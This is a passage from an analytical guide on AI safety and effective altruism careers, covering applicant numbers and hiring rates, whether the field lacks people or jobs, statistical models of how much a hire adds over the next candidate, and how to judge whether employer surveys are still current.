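The division is useful because a rejection means something different in each class. A candidate rejected for a senior job has usually fallen short of the bar, at least in the employer's opinion, and may need more experience. A candidate rejected for a junior job may have been good enough, but the employer had no room for her, in which case another employer might want her as she is. Candidates often can't tell which has happened. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), the second of the interview studies on generalists, reports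 from interviews with people at every stage of the process that many candidates learn little or nothing about why an employer turned them down.

The claim about senior jobs is truer of a field than of any one employer. A charity with 15 staff needs only one head of operations, so a second excellent candidate will have to find a job elsewhere.

The commenter was most worried about people like Alice, an imaginary 23-year-old management consultant. Alice hears that jobs in effective altruism do far more good than consultancy and that the organisations want good people. She gives up a promising career, spends a long time applying without success, and ends up worse off than when she started. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes a real applicant's similar experience. The applicant went through 20 application processes, was paid for work tests in four of them, and found the repeated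 rejections mentally hard. Throughout, the applicant felt that the community was saying how badly it needed people.

### How many apply and how many get in

The Centre for Effective Altruism published figures for 12 jobs it recruited for between January 2021 and April 2022. Seven were full recruitment rounds, and five were "expressions of interest", where people could apply for a job the Centre might want to fill later. Both kinds attracted about 54 applications per job. The Centre reported hiring 2.4 per cent of applicants in the full rounds. A critic in the comments divided the seven hires by all of the roughly 378 applications and got 1.85 per cent, or 1.1 per cent with the expressions of interest included. The Centre agreed that 1.85 per cent was more useful, because its own figure had left out a round that ended without a hire.

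That missing round is a small example of the puzzle. The two percentages imply that it drew roughly 85 applications, and the Centre made no offers.

Several sources give more recent figures. Bella, who works at 80,000 Hours, wrote under Ball's post that five rounds she had run each drew between 91 and 137 applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers its summer 2026 fellowship. Kairos, which runs the AI safety research programme SPAR, reported in 2026 that applications had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 within six months.

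| Employer or programme | Date | Applications | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism, seven full rounds | 2021–22 | about 378 | 7 hires | 1.85% |
| 80,000 Hours, five rounds | reported July 2025 | 557 | – | – |
| One AI safety organisation, one special projects job | reported 2026 | 670 | 1 at most | 0.15% at most |
| MATS fellowship | summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
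| SPAR | 2026 | 6,000 | – | – |

These counts make the competition look worse than it is, because many applications are hopeless. Some of the Centre's were incomplete or full of spelling mistakes, and only 48 per cent of applicants in its full rounds reached the first stage. Of those who did, it hired 4.7 per cent by its original method, and 9.5 per cent of those who reached the second stage. One commenter was sure that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications Ball had mentioned were worthless, though this was a guess.

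AI has probably increased the number of applications. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, recruiters described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be genuine, and one had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) says that its job board was sending employers more low-quality candidates than in 2024. Employers' median satisfaction with the board as a source of applicants was still 8 out of 10, so the extra applications don't seem to have crowded out the good ones.

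The number of applicants also depends on where the employer advertises. The Centre received 52 applications for a product manager job in 2021. When it advertised for another product manager, some job boards outside effective altruism listed the vacancy and 113 people applied. The Centre's standards hadn't changed, and its staff thought the person they had hired the first time would have been a top candidate again.

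Many employers also count the same applicants. If 1,000 people each apply for 25 of the same 100 jobs, each job gets 250 applications on average, so an applicant's odds of getting any one job look like 1 in 250. But there are only ten applicants per job, so if every employer hires somebody different, one applicant in ten will find work.

Still, removing the weak applications leaves plenty of competition. MATS used a language model to screen out people clearly below a minimum standard, and this removed only about 10 per cent of applicants. A second stage cut the number to 804, mainly to give mentors a manageable number to review. Mentors ranked 189 people they might take, and 63 of those went on the waiting list instead of receiving an offer. Those 63 are the closest match in the published figures to the ninth junior. At SPAR, Kairos saw the number of strong applicants rise too, though more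 slowly than the total.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests making better use of such people. One of its proposals is for a programme to invite people who narrowly missed a place on another programme straight to the second round of its own selection.

The Centre's product manager round also shows how an employer can have many applicants but few experienced ones. The Centre compared its round with figures for technology companies from Ashby, a recruiting platform. It hired 1 of the 28 people who passed its first screen, while the companies hired about 1 in 12. The critic concluded that the Centre was much more selective. A member of its staff thought the comparison too rough to show that, partly because none of the Centre's finalists had held the title of product manager. The job was hard to get even though the finalists had not done it before.

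### Whether the shortage is of people or of jobs

Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, gave two explanations in comments on Nick's post. Applicants often have excellent credentials but lack the skills a job requires, or know too little about effective altruism or AI safety. A problem may also need more people even though the organisations working on it have no managers free to take them on.

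Nick thought the first explanation described an employer with plenty of choice. An employer with 300 good applicants picks whoever can be useful soonest, and can ignore a person who would be just as good after a couple of months' training. Nick argued that technology companies that urgently wanted staff during the pandemic had accepted imperfect candidates and trained them. This comparison is a little unfair to small organisations. Another commenter pointed out that Google had nearly 50,000 staff in 2013, and that a company hiring on that scale can take more risks with each person.

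Nick's answer to the second explanation is harder to dismiss. He argues that organisations that have money but lack managers should be spending it on middle management and training. In the research group above, promoting a junior who is ready to supervise and filling her old place would be worth the same 400 units as hiring a third senior. GiveWell was already trying to turn its analysts into managers in 2013. But this takes time, and someone senior has to do the training.

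One way to tell a real shortage from a picky employer is to check whether jobs stay open, because an employer with plenty of suitable applicants should be able to fill a post quickly. Lauren, a recruiter in animal advocacy, told Ball that her organisation had published 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers readvertised 18 per cent of the roughly 380 high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. This is some of the best evidence that particular jobs are hard to fill. But her definition of "high-impact" took account of which skills were scarce, which may explain part of the difference. Employers may also have readvertised some jobs because the first recruit left.

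Some AI safety jobs stay open for months despite hundreds of applications, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Long vacancies therefore show that employers aren't finding what they want, but they don't show whether employers are looking for the right things.

Several critics think organisations don't hire the experienced people they say they need. Alex Parry, drawing on conversations with mid-career professionals, argued that organisations say they need experienced managers but prefer candidates with a couple of years in effective altruism to people who have held much more responsible jobs elsewhere. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* makes the same complaint about AI safety organisations that report a serious lack of senior managers. Someone with more than 20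 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for the field. If these critics are right, employers could reduce the shortage without anybody learning a new skill. But most of the evidence comes from people who had trouble getting in, and employers have sometimes found that candidates with impressive outside experience did badly in work trials.

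The argument about messaging is partly separate, because a true statement can still mislead. A commenter called Ebenezer Dukakis compared the calls for more people to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. Even if the tacos are as good as advertised, people who drove across town will be annoyed.

Barnes had told Ball in 2025 that the world needed many more people working on catastrophic risks, animal welfare and global health, whether or not effective altruism organisations were hiring. Barnes also said that almost all the jobs where people could help were outside those organisations. Bella pointed to the 715 jobs then on the board and estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists, far too few for every job to get hundreds of applications from them. Ball replied that she had been counting all applicants,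 and asked whether any of the paid jobs attracted very few. Bella couldn't say, because only the employers had that information. Many useful jobs may get hardly any suitable applicants, but nobody in the debate could name one.

Writing a more honest advertisement is also harder than it sounds. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes how careers advisers and people at a conference assured her that the field needed her skills as a web designer. After six months of treating her paid work as a side project, she had almost finished two volunteer projects for AI safety organisations but had no paid contract with any such organisation. One reader replied that people should at least say the field is short of highly skilled generalists.

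Ben West was trying to hire highly skilled people and asked how to recruit them. Putting "senior" in the job title would discourage talented young people. Requiring experience of the same task would exclude people who could do it but never had. Asking for "highly skilled" applicants would mostly test their self-confidence, and relying on referrals would limit him to people his contacts knew.

The 2018 commenter suggested that employers publish the number of applicants per place for junior jobs, which at least doesn't require anyone to judge their own talent. But many applications are hopeless, so the number of people who reached the final stage would be more informative. The number of people the employer would have hired if it had room for them would be even better.

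## Estimating what you add over the next candidate

An applicant who accepts an offer adds only the difference in value between her work and that of the person who would otherwise do the job. If the employer would leave the post empty rather than hire someone else, she adds the full value of her work.

She should also count what the runner-up does instead. Suppose she would add $20,000 a year more than he would in the job. If he joins another charity and adds $30,000 a year more than the person he displaces there, her acceptance is worth $50,000 a year in total. If he goes back to an unrelated job, it is worth $20,000. So a competitive job can be worth taking even if the employer could find someone equally good. In practice she rarely knows where the runner-up will go, and most of the argument has been about the gap between the two candidates.

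### The 2019 simulation

Some readers of 80,000 Hours assumed that when hundreds of people apply for a job, another applicant must be nearly as good as the person hired. Employers often disagreed, and some left a post empty when their first choice declined. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explores the disagreement with a simple spreadsheet model.

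The model starts with a normal distribution, the bell curve that people's heights roughly follow. The spreadsheet randomly draws small and large pools of imaginary applicants and compares the best applicant in each pool with the second best. The gap between the two shrinks as the pools get bigger and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations, so the readers are right in this case.

The next step turns each applicant's score *x* into e^*x*. This produces a log-normal distribution, in which most people cluster at the low end and a few are far above everyone else, as with incomes or academic citations. With the numbers that 80,000 Hours used, the gap between the top two applicants now grows as more people apply. A larger pool contains more people who might nearly match the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain someone far better than everyone else, and the second effect is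 larger here.

Which effect is larger depends on sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. When σ is 0.4, someone one standard deviation above the middle of the pool produces 1.5 times as much as the median applicant, and the top 5 per cent of people produce 11 per cent of all output. When σ is 1, those figures are 2.7 times and 26 per cent. 80,000 Hours found that when σ is 0.4, the gap to the next candidate stays about constant as the number of applicants grows. With a lower σ, the distribution of output is closer to a normal distribution, and with a very high σ, the gap grows almost in proportion to the number of applicants.

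The table gives the expected gap for three pool sizes. The log-normal gaps are multiples of the median applicant's output.

| Applicants | Normal (standard deviations) | Log-normal, σ = 0.4 | Log-normal, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 7.6 |

The gap in the last column grows with the number of applicants, but the best applicant's own output grows faster. As a share of that output, the gap falls from 46 per cent with ten applicants to 34 per cent with 100 and 28 per cent with 1,000.

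Even as the gap grows, each new applicant can be less useful than the last. A new applicant helps the employer only by turning out to be the best, and the 1,000th has a 1 in 1,000 chance of that. When σ is 1, the gap is 7.6 times the median applicant's output, so the 1,000th applicant adds 7.6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0076 of that output, on average. The 100th adds 0.046, six times as much. 80,000 Hours wrote that with a high enough spread, the 1,000th applicant could be almost as useful as the 100th, but that would require a much longer tail than the distribution has when σ is 1.

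Being the best also gets harder as the number of rivals grows. On a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average has a 21 per cent chance of beating nine random rivals, but practically no chance of beating 99. Even someone two standard deviations above average beats 99 rivals only 10 per cent of the time.

One organisation told 80,000 Hours that, unlike other employers, it had many similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose between them. It was hiring ten people at once, so its difficult decision was between the tenth and eleventh applicants, who are much closer in quality than the top two. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. On a bell curve with 100 applicants, it is 0.06 standard deviations, or about a sixth of the gap between the top two. Whichever distribution is right, an applicant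 who wins the last of ten places on a fellowship has probably displaced someone almost exactly as good. The gap between the last person hired and the next candidate also shrinks, more slowly, when an employer grows faster than its pool of applicants, because it hires the outstanding people first.

80,000 Hours listed several ways the model could mislead. It assumes that late applicants are as good as early ones. They may be worse if the people who suit a job best apply first, or better if the best people are busy and need persuading. Ability may also vary much less among applicants than in the whole population, because people who would be terrible at a job don't usually apply for it and very talented people look for something more senior.

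### When the employer can't see who is best

So far we have assumed that the employer knows exactly how good each candidate is. Real employers have only interviews, work tests and references, which predict performance imperfectly.

Suppose 100 people apply, their true performance follows a bell curve, and their scores in the selection process have a correlation of 0.5 with performance. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.) An applicant's expected performance is then half as far above average as her score, measured in standard deviations. The top scorer will score about 2.51 standard deviations above average, so the employer should expect her to perform 1.25 above average. The runner-up will score about 2.15, which gives an expected performance of 1.07. The expected gap in performance is 0.18 standard deviations, half of what it would be with perfect prediction,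 and the top scorer would be the better worker only about 56 per cent of the time.

The selection process is still useful, since it finds someone 1.25 standard deviations better than an applicant picked at random, but it gives little evidence about which of the top two to choose.

80,000 Hours suspected that errors of this kind would shrink all the gaps. It later tested this by multiplying each applicant's true productivity by a random factor, typically between 0.4 and 2.2, to represent the employer's mistaken impression, and found that the gaps did shrink.

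Errors do more damage when the tail is long, because much of the value of a long tail comes from picking out the superstar. The next table shows what an employer should expect from the top two of 100 applicants. In the normal pool, the average applicant produces 100 units, with a standard deviation of 40. In the log-normal pools, the median applicant produces 100 units, and the imperfect test has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of output.

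| Pool | Test | First choice | Second choice | Gap as share of first choice's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | perfect | 200 | 186 | 7% |
| Normal | 0.5 | 150 | 143 | 5% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.4 | perfect | 277 | 238 | 14% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.4 | 0.5 | 176 | 163 | 7% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | perfect | 1,359 | 901 | 34% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 0.5 | 522 | 431 | 17% |

In the most unequal pool, the imperfect test cuts the gap from 458 units to 91. A test with a correlation of 0.5 also halves the spread that the employer can act on, so the gap grows with the number of applicants only when σ is above about 0.8, instead of 0.4.

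### How well hiring tests predict performance

For years, psychologists would have said that 0.5 was realistic for a single good test. In a widely cited 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation with job performance at 0.51 for tests of general cognitive ability and 0.54 for work tests, also called work samples.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argued that many estimates of the correlation between selection methods and job performance were 0.10 to 0.20 too high, because researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its staff have similar scores, and the test seems to predict less than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. When a company hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the right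 adjustment is 67 per cent. But about 80 per cent of the studies gave the test to existing staff, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. The right adjustment for those studies is usually under 10 per cent, but researchers had been applying the larger one to all of them.

A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists the old and new estimates side by side. The last column here converts the new estimates into the expected performance gap between the top two of 100 applicants, assuming a bell curve.

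| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, were the best predictor on average, but their results varied a lot between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, the correlation would be below 0.18. Years of experience predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.07.

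The 2023 article also gives a newer estimate for cognitive ability of only 0.23, which is the most disputed number. In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski called the downgrade premature and objected that Sackett and colleagues had not corrected for range restriction or allowed for how complex the jobs were. In *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes argued that a lower figure leads to several paradoxes. Replying to another group of critics in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues wrote that they favour the correction whenever researchers have the information to make it properly, which the original studies often don't provide. The argument was still going in September 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

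An applicant to a small charity or research group doesn't need to wait for the outcome. Such employers usually combine several methods, and Sackett and colleagues found that combinations of up to five common measures had an average correlation of 0.47 with performance, compared with 0.51 under the old estimates. So 0.5 is a reasonable figure for a careful hiring round, though it is on the high side for a couple of unplanned conversations. A paid trial lasting months may predict performance better.

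### How unequal performance is

The shape of the distribution matters even more than the quality of the test, but evidence on the shape is harder to apply to a particular job.

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) tested whether a normal distribution or a power law, which has a longer tail than a log-normal, better fitted each of 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The power law fitted better in 186 samples (94 per cent). Among 490,185 academics, the top 5 per cent produced 26 per cent of the articles and the top 1 per cent produced 10 per cent. A log-normal distribution with σ = 1 would give nearly the same shares, so the most unequal pool in the tables above is plausible.

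But O'Boyle and Aguinis measured academics' performance by counting their articles in the top five journals of a field, and entertainers' performance by counting Emmy nominations. An actor who just misses a nomination counts the same as a hopeless one. In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argued that measures like these may have caused the extreme results, and that a fair measure has to reflect what people do and combine many behaviours. Supervisors' ratings do combine many behaviours, but O'Boyle and Aguinis had left them out because companies often tell supervisors to make their ratings fit a bell curve. Both criticisms seem right, because counting awards exaggerates the differences between people and fitting ratings to a curve hides them.

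Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, revised the 2012 result. They compared seven distributions instead of two, across 229 samples that ranged from film directors to bank tellers and grocery checkers. A distribution with an exponential tail fit best in 75 per cent of the samples. Such a tail is longer than a bell curve's but usually shorter than a power law's.

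This matters for the simulation because the exponential distribution is the boundary between its two results. If output is exactly exponentially distributed, the expected gap between the top two applicants equals the average applicant's output, however many people apply. With 100 applicants and a perfect test, that gap is 19 per cent of the first choice's output.

All these studies measured what people had produced after years in a job, which partly reflects luck and early success. An employer can foresee only part of that output when hiring. 80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution to use. It had seen some evidence that output follows a bell curve even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspected that a few people produce far more than the rest in the most difficult and creative work, such as academic research. An applicant for a job setting a research agenda therefore has more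 reason to expect a large gap over the next candidate than an applicant for a job running events does.

### How costs enlarge a small difference

Management time can make a modest lead over the next candidate matter a lot. In 80,000 Hours' example of three possible hires, A's $40,000 lead over B is 27 per cent of what A produces, but 80 per cent of A's value-add.

An employer may therefore care so much about its first choice for reasons other than a long tail of superstars. The closer a typical hire comes to only covering her costs, the more a modest lead over the next candidate matters. Even before she meets her rivals, an applicant can expect small differences between candidates to be important if the job needs a lot of supervision and the supervisors are very busy.

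### Whether the first choice's lead is worth a third of the job

In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, leaders put a price on getting their first choice instead of their second, and on filling the post at all. The average price for getting the first choice was 33 per cent of the average price for filling the post for junior roles and 31 per cent for senior ones, so the first choice's advantage seems to be worth about a third of the job. But a few large answers can distort a ratio of averages. The median ratio of the price for filling the post to the price for getting the first choice was 5 for junior roles and 4 for senior ones, so for a typical respondent the advantage was closer to a fifth of the job for junior roles and a quarter for senior ones.

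A commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* argued that the figure of a third should be considerably lower, especially for junior posts. Taken literally, a third means that an employer would be equally happy with its first choice working 0.68 of a full-time post or its second choice working full time, for the same salary and the same amount of management. It also suggests that a team with three vacancies would do as well by hiring its top two candidates and leaving the last post empty as by hiring its third, fourth and fifth choices. The commenter thought this could be true of some jobs, but not of most.

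The trade looks less strange if leaders had already subtracted the costs of employing someone, as some may have done. If those costs are $200,000 for a junior hire, then going by the average answers, the first choice would produce about $472,000 and the second about $383,000. The first choice could then match the second by working 81% as much.

The commenter also pointed out that leaders probably knew their first choices well and had seen their work, but knew less about the runners-up. This could easily make the first choice look better. It could also make the first choice look worse, because the leader has seen that person make mistakes but still judges the runner-up by how promising they seemed at the final interview.

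Noisy selection is a more serious objection. The commenter compared hiring with the SAT, the American university admissions test, which has a great many questions and has been refined for decades. Even so, the standard error of the difference between two scores on one section was about 40 to 45 points in 2010, on a scale from 200 to 800. The SAT therefore couldn't reliably pick out the best student in a good group, and most hiring rounds are probably less reliable. If running the same round five times would produce three or four different winners, the winner of any one round is unlikely to be far better than the runner-up. The calculations above support this. With 100 applicants, σ = 1 and a perfect test, the gap is a third, but with a realistic test it falls to 17 per cent, and on a bell curve to 5 per cent.

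David Moss, who co-wrote the survey, defended intensive hiring in the same discussion. He suggested that some of the scepticism might be about the high dollar values rather than the first choice's relative lead. He noted that the survey compared two people who had already passed a long selection process, and an employer that skipped the process might end up with its tenth-best candidate or worse. On a bell curve with 100 applicants and a test correlation of 0.5, the expected gap between the first and tenth candidates is 0.60 standard deviations, more than three times the gap between the top two. This is a good argument for careful selection, but it doesn't increase the first choice's lead over the runner-up.

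Moss's other point bears more directly on the runner-up. He wouldn't be surprised if even a slightly worse hire took up more than 60 extra hours of managers' and other staff's time a year, with a small chance of something much more expensive. In 80,000 Hours' example, a tenth of a manager's year is worth $100,000. At that rate, 60 hours a year would be worth roughly $33,000, or about $100,000 over three years, which is a little more than the average lead that leaders reported for a junior first choice. Both numbers are guesses, but they show how one of two people with similar ability could have a lead of a third if the other needs an extra hour of somebody's time each week.

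## Judging whether a survey is still current

How much better an applicant is than the next candidate also depends on when she applies. A charity that struggled to find one good head of operations in 2018 might have had several to choose from a year later. Someone who plans to train first has a harder problem, because employers' needs may have changed since the survey by the time she finishes training.

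### Dating the answers

Before relying on a survey, a reader can ask four questions:

1. When did employers give their answers?
2. What period did the question cover?
3. When would I be ready to start work?
4. What has changed since the employers answered?

The first two usually take a few minutes. The publication date can make a survey seem more recent than it is. MATS's 2026 report, for example, is based on interviews from the end of 2025.

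| Survey | Answers collected | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 2018 | June 2018 | to mid-2023 |
| Leaders, 2019 | around 1 July 2019 | to mid-2024 |
| Meta Coordination Forum | 2024 | to 2029 |
| MATS, second report | October to December 2025 | the present, plus forecasts for up to five years |

Suppose a reader in December 2026 is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in autumn 2027. She would be ready for work in mid-2029. The periods that leaders considered in the 2018 and 2019 surveys are over, and the period covered by the 2024 survey will end at about the time she starts applying for jobs. A civil servant who could change jobs next month would do so well within the 2024 survey's period, although its answers are about two years old.

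Todd raised the same problem in his 80,000 Hours list of misconceptions about talent gaps. He wrote that organisations often talk about what will limit them over the next year or so, while someone investing in skills and contacts should probably think 5 to 20 years ahead. Partly for this reason, 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2018 about the next five years.

Working out what has changed takes longer. New funding can create a shortage quickly. Todd wrote that from 2014, large funders such as Open Philanthropy moved into several of the fields that 80,000 Hours recommended, and demand for certain key staff jumped before enough people could acquire the skills. A need can also disappear because employers have met it or changed their plans. 80,000 Hours said that the lowest-scoring skills of 2017 scored low partly because some organisations had just hired people with those skills and many had given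 marketing a lower priority.

### How fast the rankings move

In 2016 organisations reported significant demand for web developers, but a year later web development was near the bottom of the list of talent needs, and it stayed there in 2018. The 2016 survey asked different questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, a student who took up web development because of the 2016 survey, and needed two years to become employable, would have finished when few leaders still named it as a need. 80,000 Hours said in 2017 that the demand could return just as quickly, but by 2019 web development had lost about five of its six remaining votes.

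Across the two questions, votes for operations rose from 23 in 2017 to 41 in 2018, then fell to about 25 in 2019, after adjusting for the number of respondents and votes. 80,000 Hours described operations as near the middle of the pack among respondents' own needs in 2017. This slightly exaggerates the rise, because operations was joint fourth of 19 skills that year, though with only half as many votes as the top two.

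The 2019 survey repeated the 2018 question about the next five years, so the two periods overlap by four years. Leaders who were forecasting should have given similar answers both times, unless they had learned something important in between. Apart from changes in who responded, the most likely explanation for the fall is that many leaders reported what they were short of that summer, not what they expected to need over the next five years.

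Animal advocacy has a better yearly series. Rethink Priorities surveys the leaders who attend the Animal Advocacy Strategy Forum, an annual meeting of animal charities, and asks which skills the movement will need more of over the next five years. The table combines results from Rethink Priorities' *2022 Effective Animal Advocacy Forum Survey*, its 2023 survey, and *2024 Animal Advocacy Strategy Forum* (Autric and McAuliffe, 2024).

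| Skill | September 2022 (25 people) | July 2023 (35) | May 2024 (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, policy and lobbying | 64% | 66% | 76% |
| Management | 48% | 40% | 66% |
| Fundraising | 28% | 69% | 59% |
| Campaigning | 16% | 29% | 52% |
| Knowledge of the developing world or neglected populous countries | 68% | 71% | 52% |

With random samples of this size, differences between two years would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the rise in government and policy expertise could easily be chance. The 41-point jump in fundraising within ten months almost certainly isn't. Money had become somewhat tighter, as the share of respondents who said that cost often or always limited their organisation rose from 56 to 66 per cent.

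The meeting may have affected the 2023 answers, because attendees completed the survey at the end, after discussing fundraising as one of the movement's main goals. In 2024 they completed it on the first day, before any discussion of strategy, and 59 per cent still chose fundraising. So the discussion can't explain most of the rise since 2022.

The 2018 and 2024 leader surveys are hard to compare because the first counted votes and the second used ratings, but the top and bottom of the lists look similar. Management and policy expertise were still near the top in Rethink Priorities' 2024 results, and philosophy was still last. The trend for machine learning is less clear. It had 19 votes as a community need in 2018, and leaders gave most technical skills lower ratings in 2024, but the categories don't match closely enough to show that demand fell.

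80,000 Hours gave readers two different messages in 2018. In its survey report, it concluded that needs were stable, so skills and experience in the most wanted areas could be valuable in the long run. On 12 November it published Todd's list, in which he warned that skill bottlenecks can change rapidly. Some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had just attracted so many good applicants that employers couldn't choose between the best. Organisations were also getting better at absorbing new staff as they settled their plans and appointed managers.

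Todd's warning has held up better for particular jobs. The claim of stability was based on surveys taken ten months apart, and in that time the number of leaders who wanted operations staff for their own organisations had doubled. But the survey report was right about management and government experience, which have stayed near the top in both movements for years. Perhaps this is because both take years of practice, so short courses can't produce many people who have them. Someone choosing a long training programme has more reason to trust a need that recurs in several surveys than the top need in the latest one.

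### When many people train for the same shortage

Publicising a shortage can help to end it. The 2018 report directed readers to an article and two podcasts about the lack of operations staff, and the write-up of the 2019 survey suggested that the community had begun to close the gap. Nobody counted how many readers had gone into operations, so it is a guess that the publicity helped, but economists have studied the general pattern for decades.

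Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, applied it to engineering. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) sets out the steps:

- Demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958.
- A degree takes about four years, so employers compete for the engineers who already exist. Pay rises, and employers complain of a shortage.
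- The high pay attracts more students. Four years later they graduate together, and employers will hire them all only at lower pay. People start talking about a glut.
- Fewer students enrol, so four years after that engineers are scarce again.

On a graph of supply and demand, the path spirals inwards like a cobweb.

80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains the model's two assumptions for people choosing careers. The first is that training takes time, which is plainly reasonable. The second is that students choose a profession based on current pay and ignore the profession's history. 80,000 Hours recommends averaging earnings over many years instead.

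A survey can have the same effect even if salaries never change. Suppose a field creates 100 posts for grantmakers every two years, and training takes two years. In 2026 only 60 trained people are available, so employers truthfully report that they can't fill 40 posts, and 240 people start training. Those who finish without finding a post leave the field.

| Year | Posts to fill | Trained people | Result | People who start training |
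|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 60 | 40 posts empty | 240 |
| 2028 | 140 | 240 | 100 people without a post | 50 |
| 2030 | 100 | 50 | 50 posts empty | – |

People who started training in 2026, when everyone was discussing the shortage, have a 58 per cent chance of a post if they are all equally good. People who start in 2028, when employers have far more applicants than they need, are certain of one. The employers were right each time, but the 2026 readers needed to know how many other people were about to start training.

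Real swings are probably milder than in the cobweb model, where students look only at current wages. Ryoo and Rosen's *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) compared that model with other ways students might form expectations. It found that students partly anticipate future demand for engineers, and that a model with forward-looking students fits the American data. According to a National Academies summary of a workshop on the paper, this implies that supply is less volatile than in the cobweb model. Workshop participants doubted how well this applies to people with PhDs, whose training takes much longer.

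Some evidence also supports Freeman. The thesis *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* extended his model to 1986 and found that it tracked enrolment closely, with research spending and relative starting salaries among the important influences. Kuehn and Salzman argue that engineering is prone to such cycles because its curriculum is long and fixed and because employers have difficulty finding substitutes for engineering skills. Engineering students can at least look up past salaries, but a would-be AI safety grantmaker is unlikely to find comparable figures for her field, so she may be worse at anticipating a glut.

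The length of training affects how long a shortage lasts. After the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, employers could recruit engineers from abroad within a year, which made cycles of shortage and surplus faster and changes in pay smaller. AI safety employers could similarly recruit project managers from other industries, so a shortage of Amplifiers could end fairly soon after they start doing so. A shortage of people who can set a research agenda should last longer, because they take longer to train.

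Computer science may be going through a cycle of this kind now. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, attributes the subject's long boom to high and rising pay, and thinks the class of 2026 may be the peak. Enrolment fell by 8.1 per cent in the 2025–26 school year (Rumage, 2026, *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), job prospects for young computer science graduates have clearly worsened but are still better than for graduates in most other subjects.

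Having fewer competitors at graduation is a good reason to enrol now only if demand holds up. In the cobweb model, demand jumps once and then stays at the new level while supply overshoots. If AI permanently reduces the need for junior programmers, fewer graduates may not lead to a new shortage. Researchers still disagree about how much of young workers' difficulty is due to AI.

### How urgently leaders wanted people

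Training also has a cost if the work is urgent. In 2018 80,000 Hours asked leaders to think of a good recent hire, and to say how long a delay would make two people of the same ability, arriving later, only as valuable as that one person arriving when they did. If the answer is X years, the implied annual discount rate r satisfies

(1 + r)^X = 2.

The last column of the table shows how much more useful someone would have to become during a two-year delay to make up for it. The median answer of two years gives 41 per cent, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41.

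| Answer | Delay (X) | Discount rate | Usefulness needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 6 years | 12% | 1.3 times |
| Median | 2 years | 41% | 2 times |
| 90th percentile | 0.7 years | 169% | 7 times |
| Highest (three people) | 0.5 years | 300% | 16 times |

Suppose a two-year degree would make someone 50 per cent more useful. She should take it if the discount rate is 12 per cent, but start work now if it is 41 per cent. The 24 people who answered disagreed too much about the rate for it to help her decide.

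80,000 Hours called the rates astonishingly high and warned strongly against using them to make substantial changes to a career. It also suggested several reasons the rates might be right. A project may fail if it doesn't get the right person immediately, or a problem may be so urgent that any delay is dangerous. New staff can also recruit and manage others, so hiring them early helps the organisation grow sooner. This last reason applies much better to a senior researcher than to a junior who needs supervision.

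The question may also have measured how little leaders valued a second, similar hire, since a few respondents told 80,000 Hours that a duplicate of the first would have been of little use and hardly counted in their answers. If a leader thinks the second person would be worth only a fifth as much as the first and answers "two years", her real discount rate solves (1 + r)² = 1.2, which gives about 10 per cent, but 80,000 Hours would have recorded 41 per cent. Leaders seemed less impatient for donations, with a median discount rate of 16 per cent, although 80,000 Hours had very little confidence in that figure either.

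### How MATS's forecasts are doing

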